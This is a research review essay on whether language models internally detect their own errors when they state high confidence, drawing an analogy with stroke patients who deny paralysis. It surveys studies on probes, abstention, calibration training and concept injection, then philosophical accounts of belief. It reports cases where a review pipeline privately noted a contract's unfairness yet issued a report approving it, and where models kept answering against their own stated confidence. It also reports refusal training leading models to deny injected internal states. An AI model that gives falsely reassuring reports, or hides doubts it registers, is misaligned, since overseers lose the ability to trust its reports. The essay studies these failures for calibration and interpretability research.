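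A strict criterion could explain this, as it could for blindsight. Gemma may have doubted those answers, but too little to reject them. In support of this, how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no" in its verdicts predicted which wrong answers it would change, with an AUROC of 0.91. So the doubt was already present in the verdict probabilities and was lost only when the verdict was reduced to one word. The request for a second answer may also have hinted that the first was wrong, although Gemma kept nearly all of its right answers after the same request.

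#### What the internal state added

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's internal state at the line break just after its answer, before the request to check that answer. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted whether Gemma would reject the answer with an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. The best combination of stated confidence and answer probability reached only 0.72. This shows that Gemma's internal state already reflected its later verdict, but because the analysis covered only wrong answers, it doesn't show that those verdicts were accurate.

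Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers and corrected about a third of them. Neither its stated confidence nor its verdict predicted which revisions would succeed. The probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61 for Gemma and 0.77 for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The internal state therefore contained some information about which errors the model could fix. Gemma doesn't seem to have used that information to decide what to revise, because its revisions succeeded about as often for answers it had endorsed as for those it had rejected.

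To test whether the state at the line break affects the verdict, the researchers scrambled the answer in the prompt, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the normal state at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring it at two later positions had no effect, although probes could also predict the verdict from those positions. This shows that a probe can find information where the model does not use it.

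Restoring the state at the line break changed what Gemma did, so this state differs from the signal that Yuan and colleagues called "diagnostic, not causal". But the state may also carry information about what the answer was. With the answer scrambled, restoring the state could have helped simply by giving Gemma information about which answer it was supposed to judge.

### Answering whatever the penalty

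Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave ten models questions worth 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and minus λ for a wrong answer, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. The models also had to state their confidence. If c is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

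c − (1 − c)λ

which is positive only when c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 it pays to answer above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 10 the cut-off is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

As the penalty rose, neither stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much, and models went on answering almost everything. These are results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled so that getting everything wrong comes to nearly −1:

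| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Actual score | Score if decisions had followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano is the clearest case. At 51% confidence and a penalty of 10, it could expect to lose about 4.4 points per answer, whereas it would have lost no points by abstaining. This is the reverse of denial, as when a patient admits the paralysis in an interview but then reaches for a tray as if both hands worked. Gemini and Qwen are less striking because their stated confidence was close to the level at which answering would have been sensible. Their main problem was that this confidence was far too high.

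A model can sometimes score better by not following its stated confidence. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81%, but it did so well that following its stated confidence when penalties were high would have slightly lowered its score.

### How both findings can hold

The abstention experiments mainly tested which questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it declines more of them when the penalty for mistakes is higher. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below 20%, whatever the penalty. Its choices depend entirely on its confidence, so raising or lowering that confidence would change them. But it would decline equally often at a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 100, and it would lose heavily at the higher penalty.

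That can't be the whole explanation, because abstention did rise with the threshold in the last phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. But their prompt stated the threshold and included declining as one of five numbered options. Models in the other study had to work out the threshold from the penalty and were asked for their "best answer", which does little to encourage abstention. Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

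Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The original threshold prompt had little effect on Gemma, so they tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. These choices were reasonable for studying how abstention works when it occurs, but they mean the results don't show how often models abstain of their own accord.

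Moon measured the effect of the prompt directly in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to answer only if they had at least a 75% chance of being right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required chance from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. So a model can abstain often without applying the threshold.

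Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to judge this themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the confidence threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04. At least in these small models, poor decisions don't imply that an internal signal is missing or hidden, because the models could not apply the rule even when the prompt gave them the probability. Larger models respond more to the threshold. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues that Moon cites, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all of them would have scored higher by never answering.

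### What guessing rates measure

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on a large set of factual questions. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

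The rate can't show that GPT-6 Astra has a much better sense of what it doesn't know than its predecessor had. Suppose that two models could each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines 60 questions at random and gets 20 right and 20 wrong. Its rate is 25%, because it answered 20 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. The second declines 30 questions, all of which it would have got wrong, and gets 50 right and 20 wrong. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The second model is much better at choosing which questions to decline but has the worse rate.

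MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in one ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%, but it is a very small model that probably just declines most questions. A high rate is equally ambiguous, since a model may have a good internal signal and guess anyway because its training rewarded guessing. Accuracy rose only modestly when the rate dropped from 92% to 51%, so OpenAI may have improved the signal or made the model readier to decline. To tell which, one would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got wrong.

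### A problem noted in private and missing from the report

A model can also act on a suspected error when it reviews a document, by reporting the problem or leaving it out. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, studied this with ten model configurations and four long documents, each containing four contradictions between distant sections. For example, one clause in a contract capped the compensation payable at 200%, while another removed the cap for data breaches. In one condition, a single copy of the model read the whole document. In the other, which Fukui calls orchestration, five copies each reviewed different sections and a further step merged their reviews into one report.

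Orchestration made every capable model miss far more contradictions. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning did best, but the share it missed rose from 23% to 74%. This is unsurprising, because a copy that has seen only one of two conflicting clauses can't notice the conflict.

Fukui also asked the copies for private notes while they worked. In one run with Opus 4.7, one copy noted that the contract was "not balanced", and another described how several clauses, read together, all favoured the same party. The final report flagged none of the four contradictions and approved the work. Fukui compares this to anosodiaphoria, or indifference to a deficit, rather than anosognosia, arguing that the model had recognised the problem.

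It isn't clear that the model had noticed the clash between particular clauses. The quoted notes describe only the contract's unfairness, and a contract can favour one party throughout without contradicting itself. Fukui also collected the notes separately from the reviews, so the step that produced the report may never have received them. In that case, the information was lost between copies of the model, rather than disregarded by a copy that had it.

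How often this happens is also unknown. Fukui used another model to identify reports that gave false reassurance, but only 17% to 50% of those it flagged were real cases, and a search for reassuring phrases did no better. A more convincing test would be to ask the copy that writes the report, just before it starts, whether any two clauses conflict. If it identified the contradiction and then approved the contract without mentioning it, indifference would be a much better description.

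## Why the signal does not reach the model's words

A model can state high confidence in a wrong answer for at least three reasons. Its internal states may contain no sign of doubt about the answer. They may contain a sign of doubt that never reaches the later layers, where the model forms its report. Or the sign may reach those layers, but tendencies learned in training still raise the stated confidence.

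Lu's results make it a serious possibility that a model has no internal signal of its error when it firmly endorses a wrong answer. Where there is a signal, researchers can intervene to find out whether it is blocked from reaching the model's words or whether a learned habit inflates the stated confidence. Changing a blocked signal should not change the stated confidence. If habit is the cause, the same signal should produce different reports when the wording or format of the question changes.

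### From the answer to the stated number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence ratings. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating, which the model gave after a final colon. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, altering its internal state at the line break should not affect the rating, because the model processes the line break before it reads the request.

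Pushing the model's internal state at the line break after its answer towards high or low confidence changed the rating. This worked best at layers 21 to 25. Altering the state at the final colon also changed the rating, but worked best at layers 30 to 35. Altering the token just after the line break had no effect. So the model apparently forms an estimate as soon as it has answered, stores it at the line break and retrieves it later.

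The stored state must carry some information about confidence itself, not only the answer for the model to judge on request. Kumaran and colleagues copied the state from a question with a low confidence rating into a different question with a high one. The rating fell by more than it did when the copied state came from another question with a high rating.

The line break is only one route. In a version with a shorter prompt, preventing the final colon from drawing on the line break changed at most 21% of the ratings, while doing the same with a control token changed about 10%. Still, the experiments rule out a complete block, because some kind of internal estimate reaches the model's words.

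It is less clear how good that estimate is. The state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates its answer using more than those probabilities. Yet stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the word probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75, so whatever else goes into the stored estimate did not make the report more accurate.

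Part of the problem is just which percentage each confidence rating stands for. In their abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues changed these percentages and reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032. This corrects general overconfidence, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when a model gives both the same rating.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

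Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the fault lies in the connection between a model's internal signal of its accuracy and the confidence it states. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

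Suppose that an internal state has only two numbers. Ten times the first is the percentage chance of a right answer, and ten times the second is the confidence the model states. The two directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are exactly perpendicular. Here are two models that fit this description, with four questions each:

| Model | Internal states | Chance of a right answer | Stated confidence |
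|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 9), (9, 8), (3, 9), (3, 8) | 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 90%, 80%, 90%, 80% |
| B | (9, 9), (7, 8), (5, 7), (3, 6) | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% | 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% |

In both models, changing the first number alone doesn't affect stated confidence. But model A's stated confidence carries no information about whether it is right, while model B's ranks the questions perfectly. So when two directions are perpendicular, one quantity can change without the other, but the two can still be related across real questions.

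How much the two readings vary together matters more, then. Miao and Ungar checked this by extracting several directions for each quantity and comparing them on the same questions. The strongest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Qwen was therefore closer to model A, though less extreme.

This need not conflict with the stored estimate in Gemma, because Gemma rated an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem they had not attempted. Their models were also much smaller than Gemma, and the Qwen model behind these figures had no instruction training.

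Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning makes the directions for confidence and accuracy less similar, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". When they asked the model only for a confidence rating, the two directions (calculated this time from differences between averages) had a similarity of up to +0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. However, they asked for the rating first and recorded the internal states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At most, the prospect of solving the problem could have caused the change.

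The researchers then used a probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each mathematics problem, and pushed its internal states along the confidence direction until its stated confidence matched the estimate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 36 to 11 percentage points in Qwen, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 15 to 4 in Llama. This shows that the information was available and that stated confidence is easy to change. But the researchers connected the two themselves, and they could have got much the same result by printing the probe's estimate.

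### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), which compared three ways of expressing doubt, provides better evidence for learned habits. It tested Qwen3-4B with short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. The model could be certain where the pencil was if the story ruled out two boxes, but should have expressed doubt if the story ruled out only one.

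When the story left the matter open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when choosing between words like "is" and "might", and in 27% when the alternative was "I don't know". When it had to give a score from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of cases. The stories were the same each time, so the model must have had the information in most of the cases where it answered 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts from the internal states. Twenty features were largely responsible for expressions of doubt. Suppressing them reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, but suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect. This model seems to express certainty by default.

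Strengthening the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the choice of words and 30 of 82 failures to answer "I don't know", but only one of 241 errors in the scores. The effect of the same internal signal therefore depended heavily on the format of the report, as one would expect if habit were responsible.

But the 80% figure may be exaggerated. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, without having it answer first. A model that was confident the answer could not be determined might reasonably choose 5. The doubt in these stories also came from the evidence, not the model's own fallibility, so the study shows how a model expresses uncertainty but not whether it can detect its mistakes.

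In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. They replaced wrong answers that the models had rated highly with the right ones, and selected the cases in which confidence then dropped. They traced the difference in confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Altering ten of these reduced calibration error on PopQA questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama.

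These components may be expressing the models' internal assessment rather than suppressing a doubt, because in the selected cases the models rated their own wrong answers above the correct ones. The improvement in calibration is also ambiguous, because a model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would have a calibration error of zero even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

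### What ordinary training does to the report

If habits inflate stated confidence, they must come from training. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with probability-based confidence in 30 models. The average correlation between the two was only 0.135 across individual questions in eight classification tasks.

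Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had mixed effects:

| Measure | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and probability-based confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The rise in correlation fell just short of significance (p = 0.054), but the rise in calibration error was very clear. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make stated confidence too high without weakening its link to the model's probabilities, which would be hard to explain if the signal were blocked from reaching the model's words.

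The correlations are also low because many models gave nearly every answer a confidence of 8 or 10 out of 10, and ratings that hardly vary can't track differences between answers. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, because many different internal states produce the same number.

Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the probabilities. In contrast, criticism made patients more aware of their paralysis in a study by Besharati and colleagues.

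Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese texts, with no training in how to answer. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well, on 92 real and 92 invented historical events. Perplexity was 2.4 times as high for the invented events as for the real ones, and 4.2 times as high for real events with one invented detail, such as a famous poet passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

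During training, the ratio for invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 on a smaller set of prompts, but the share of replies to unfamiliar questions that expressed doubt varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. Replies to familiar questions expressed doubt more often (8.3%) than replies to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In classical texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned the phrase as a courtesy.

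The rise in the ratio is weak evidence because Chen and colleagues tracked it on only three prompts of each kind. The larger comparison is more convincing. They found a similar difference in all four English models they tested and in the largest of three Japanese ones, but none of the models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions.

Still, a model can be surprised by a passage without having information that its next sentence will be false. These models only continue text, and an invented story is a natural continuation of an invented premise. The study does make it plausible that a model has to learn to link internal surprise to words of doubt. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that this requires explicit training, but they did not train any of the models to express doubt.

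### Training a model to state its doubts

Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Probes on its internal states reached up to 0.84.

Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it mistakes. This plan failed, with the AUROC falling to 0.51 and accuracy dropping from 57% to 50%.

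The model learned to state 95% because nearly all the remaining questions had a target of 95%. When Cacioli added the 893 excluded questions, the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.77. A model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.50, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format.

This rescue was not part of the registered plan. After the training, the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy was still only 50%. Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own sampled answers, but identifying the correct ones requires an answer key, so the training gave the model information about its errors that it could not have worked out from those answers alone.

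Other methods reward good estimates directly. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains. A model gains nothing from admitting doubt under that scheme. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) instead uses a logarithmic score. In its simplest form, a model that states a confidence of p receives

log p if the answer is right, and log(1 − p) if it is wrong.

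A model earns the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being right. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 70%, its average reward is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or about −0.61. If it states 95%, the average falls to about −0.93, because the occasional confident mistake is penalized so heavily.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training reduced Llama-3-8B's average penalty on this kind of score from 4.99 to 0.50. A model that always stated 50% confidence would have a penalty of 0.69. The training mainly moved wrong answers from high to low confidence, rather than just lowering confidence in every answer.

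#### An old signal or a new estimate

Training could improve stated confidence by connecting it to a signal the model already had, or by teaching the model something new, such as which topics it tends to get wrong. A classifier can learn which topics those are from the wording of questions alone.

The results for Llama suggest that training connected an existing signal to the model's output, because it mainly changed how the later layers turned internal states into a stated number. Training the same kind of model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning appeared to change its computation more deeply. Whether training only connects an existing signal may therefore depend on what researchers train a model to produce.

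Probes on Gemma before the training did better than its stated confidence did afterwards, so the training did not need to add any information. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Much of what Gemma learned was apparently specific to trivia. Similarly, the models that Izawa and colleagues trained to report quantization failed with unfamiliar methods.

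A direct test would compare the trained model's stated confidence on each question with the outputs of a probe on the original model and of a classifier given only the question. If training gave the model access to a signal it already had, its stated confidence should share more mistakes with the probe than with the classifier.

### Reporting an injected concept

When a model makes an error, researchers can never be sure what signal it had available to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by injecting concepts into a model. Lindsey recorded the model's internal state when it was asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average state for other words, and added the difference to the model's internal states during a later conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether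 it detected an injected thought.

At best, models including Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

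Some failures look like denial with implicit knowledge, but they don't show that the model had registered an intrusion. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." An injected concept makes a model more likely to write about that concept whatever the question, so the mention of the ocean shows only that the injection affected the model's words.

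*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The model seems to have detected that something was unusual but not which concept had been injected.

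Even the detections should be partly discounted, because at many layers Qwen was just as likely to report that a different model had received an injection. At one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so it probably did detect some, but far fewer than 54%.

Lederman and Mahowald also examined trials in which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this increase. Information about the injection was evidently already influencing the answer in the middle layers.

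*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this suppression in Gemma 3 27B to features that produce "no" by default. Signs of an injection can switch these features off. Before any training in how to respond, Gemma reported an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Yet training models to refuse certain requests also seems to make them deny having internal states. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 11% to 64%, and its false alarms from zero to 7%.

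In terms of signal detection theory, refusal training may have left the signal intact and made the model much more cautious about reporting it. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a detection rate of 64% with 7% false alarms corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.8. With the same sensitivity and a criterion strict enough to reduce detections to 11%, the model would give a false alarm in only about one trial in 1,000.

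Another experiment comes closest to showing that training can give a model access to an internal signal. The researchers trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's internal states on every trial, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Since the vector was always the same, it could not indicate whether a concept was present, so that information must already have been in the model.

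However, an injected concept is a large, artificial disturbance, and a wrong answer may leave no comparable trace. Researchers could test this with the same method by training one constant vector to improve a model's judgements of its own answers, then checking whether it helps with wrong answers that the model had firmly endorsed.

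## Whether hidden information counts as knowledge or belief

When a patient says that both hands work and then lifts a tray by the middle, it is tempting to say that the patient really knows about the paralysis. It is just as tempting to say that a model which declines a hard question knows that it would get it wrong. The argument for saying so has three premises:

1. The behaviour of the patient or model varies with the deficit.
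2. The best explanation is an internal state that represents the deficit.
3. That state belongs to the patient or model as a whole, not merely to one of its subsystems.

The conclusion is that the patient or model knows about the deficit.

The claim about behaviour is the least doubtful. Gripping at the middle suits someone with one usable hand, and Kumaran and colleagues could make Gemma decline more or fewer questions by shifting its internal confidence.

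It is harder to say what the internal state represents. The patient's brain may contain the information that the left arm is paralysed, or only that trays tip when held at one end. Only information about the paralysis would also help with a task involving a glove, so patients who denied their paralysis but managed both tasks are better candidates for knowledge than a patient observed only with a tray. Similarly, a model may contain a sign that its answer is doubtful, or may just have learned to decline questions of that kind. A model that declines has more or less admitted doubt, so it resembles the patient only if it also states high confidence in the same answer.

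Philosophers disagree most about when a state belongs to the whole person. Most think that knowing something requires believing it, so whether hidden information counts as knowledge depends largely on what a belief is.

### States below the level of belief

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, discusses an experiment in which men saw two almost identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. They found the retouched face more attractive but couldn't say why. Their brains had presumably registered the size of the pupils, but Stich denies that the men believed the pupils were larger. He calls such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

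One reason is that people can normally report their beliefs. The other is that beliefs combine freely to produce new ones. If the men had also noticed that the earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph, they wouldn't have concluded that several features were larger.

The reporting test doesn't settle much for stroke patients. Stich asks what people could report if they were psychologically and physiologically normal and no mental mechanism blocked access to the belief. A person who has just had a stroke isn't physiologically normal, so failing to report the paralysis doesn't show that the person lacks a belief in it.

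The test of consequences is more useful. Patients who believe their left arm is paralysed should conclude that they can't tie a knot in the usual way and that the doctor is right. If the information changes how they hold a tray but leads to none of these conclusions, it is more like the information about the pupils. One could test a model in the same way. Suppose it contains a sign of doubt about a minor novelist's birth year. If its confidence about the novelist's age at death is also lower, the doubt has consequences beyond the original question. The abstention experiments did not test this.

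Harman set a much lower standard. He argued that even stimulation of the retina counts as belief, because the brain uses it in inference. Stich replied that inference can involve states that are not beliefs. Stich seems right, because by Harman's standard almost every internal state that affects a model's answer could count as a belief.

However, Stich's standard also casts doubt on whether the denial expresses a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what people say are less sophisticated than they seem, and that these states, like those behind other behaviour, meet such standards imperfectly. Many patients who say they can walk do not object to staying in bed. If beliefs must have wide consequences, it isn't obvious that these patients fully believe what they say.

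### Automatic reactions

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes visitors to a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they still feel dizzy and tense up as if to retreat. Gendler attributes this to an "alief", a state that links an appearance with a feeling and a tendency to act. The surroundings can trigger an alief whatever the person believes.

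Another of Gendler's examples makes it awkward to say that the patient with the tray believes the arm works but alieves that it doesn't. Gendler had left a wallet at home, borrowed cash from a friend and, while thanking the friend, searched a bag for the wallet to put the cash in. Gendler's belief was up to date, but the habit was not. The patient's case is the reverse, because the grip suits the arm as it is now and the denial suits the arm as it was before the stroke.

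Gendler takes belief to be the attitude that responds to evidence, as Schwitzgebel explains in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. By that test, the state that guides the patients' grip may be a better candidate for belief than their denial. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims, and these patients may be a case that aliefs don't explain.

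Alief better describes some of the models' choices in Ackerman's experiments, such as passing on questions that asked for a number. The models apparently reacted to how the question looked rather than to doubt about a particular answer.

### Neither believing nor failing to believe

According to Schwitzgebel's *In Between* (2001), some people are in an in-between state of belief, where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. On this view, believing something means having a large cluster of tendencies, such as saying it, acting on it and drawing conclusions from it, and people can have some of these tendencies without the others.

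Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed but still drives towards it on the next two mornings. Ben is like the patients who admit that they are paralysed and then try to walk. The patient with the tray does the reverse, saying something false but acting in line with the facts.

Other philosophers disagree about whether people in such cases believe what they say, believe what their behaviour suggests, switch between the two, or believe both at once. Switching is plausible for patients who admit the paralysis at one moment and deny it the next. It is less plausible for those who say they will use two hands and then immediately reach for the middle of the tray, since they would have to switch at just the right moment each time. Describing such a patient as, for example, 30% sure of the paralysis does not help much either, because someone that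 unsure should hesitate when asked about it, but many deniers answer confidently.

Whether to simply say that the patient knows about the deficit may then depend on why someone is asking. "Yes" is a reasonable answer for a nurse who is trying to predict whether the patient will drop the tray, but "no" is better for a relative who wants to know whether someone still has to tell the patient.

Schwitzgebel's view probably describes these patients most accurately, but it doesn't explain them. As Moore (2023) points out in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, the view identifies belief with a pattern in what people do, not with whatever causes that pattern. On this view, a signal that a probe finds in a model can't be part of a belief if it has no effect on what the model says or does.

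### Whether patients deceive themselves

Levy argued in 2009 that some of these patients really do hold contradictory beliefs. Porcher (2015), in *Can Anosognosia Vindicate Traditionalism about Self-Deception?*, explains that Levy counts patients as deceiving themselves if they meet three conditions:

- They believe that the limb is healthy.
- They also believe, or strongly suspect, that it is impaired, and this disturbs them.
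- They believe that it is healthy because of this disturbing belief or suspicion.

Levy's evidence includes patients' admissions after cold water and the woman who preferred the house that was not on fire. Porcher replies that a brain can represent a paralysis without the patient believing they are paralysed, and that results from neglect may not apply to denial. The evidence from the burning house has since weakened, because Moore, Hobden and colleagues found that the effect is rare.

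Levy also points out that some patients admit the paralysis when a doctor gently presses them, but Porcher notes that they may have only just discovered it. Another patient claimed that the paralysed arm was stronger than the good one. Ramachandran took this exaggeration as a sign of hidden knowledge, whereas Porcher thinks the patient may have made it up. If admitting weakness and boasting of strength both count as signs of knowledge, it is hard to see what a patient could say that would count as evidence against such knowledge.

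Levy's words "or strongly suspect" weaken the case further, because a suspicion is not knowledge. Levy was responding to Mele, who argued that people can deceive themselves without believing the truth. They need only want something to be true and treat the evidence in a biased way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Mele added in a later version that they consciously believe there is a significant chance they are wrong. So showing that a patient's denial was motivated wouldn't show that the patient knew about the paralysis.

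The account that Sims (2017) defends in *Can Anosognosia for Hemiplegia be Explained as Motivated Self-Deception?* is possible, but it also doesn't require a hidden belief in the paralysis. Critics had objected that motives can't explain why denial follows damage to particular parts of the brain, or why a patient may deny being paralysed but not being blind. Sims replies that this is a problem only for theories that explain denial by motives alone. On Sims's account, brain damage might make old beliefs about the body too resistant to evidence, while differences between patients before the stroke affect how they deny the paralysis.

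Hirstein, in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, also denies that the conflict is between two beliefs. Porcher goes further and recommends attributing neither belief when the evidence points both ways, because a pair of contradictory beliefs explains nothing. This seems too cautious about the belief that the arm works, which explains why patients say they can tie a shoelace and why Ramachandran's patients gave up easy prizes to try tying one. A belief in the paralysis would explain much less of what most deniers do.

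Levy's conditions do not clearly apply to a model that abstains. The experiments show that low confidence affects the model's choices, but they do not show that it finds its doubts disturbing.

### What a model would need to have a belief

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs on almost all the theories of belief it considers. On Stalnaker's theory, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. By this standard, a model that wants points and declines a question when mistakes are heavily penalized behaves as if it believed its answer was doubtful. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, kept answering although its stated confidence was far too low to justify the risk.

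That model's behaviour may not be typical of the best models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested how well attributed beliefs predict models' actions in decision problems, and found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. If this holds more widely, such models are less likely to act on beliefs they don't report.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The signal that controls Gemma's abstention meets the standard of use. Most signals of error do worse on uniformity, because probes trained on one subject often fail on others. Uniformity is a matter of degree, so these failures weaken the case for belief but do not rule it out.

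Contradictory answers are not enough to show contradictory beliefs either. A model may say that a program has a security flaw and then, when prompted differently, that its analysis doesn't justify this conclusion. Agolli would count the conclusion as a belief only if the model relied on it in its later reasoning and actions, and would count the judgement that it is unjustified as a belief only if that judgement affected what the model reports and whether it asks for a check.

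### When obeying the self-assessment makes things worse

Agolli uses such conflicts to argue that an agent can be wise to keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. If an evaluator warns about 1,000 conclusions and nine in ten of its warnings are right, the reasoning was sound in 100 cases and unsound in 900.

The agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. Its self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a separate check.

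| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one. By following the signal, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. If it also gave up every conclusion it rejected in its self-assessment, it would keep 38 sound ones and one unsound one, and its score would fall to 37.

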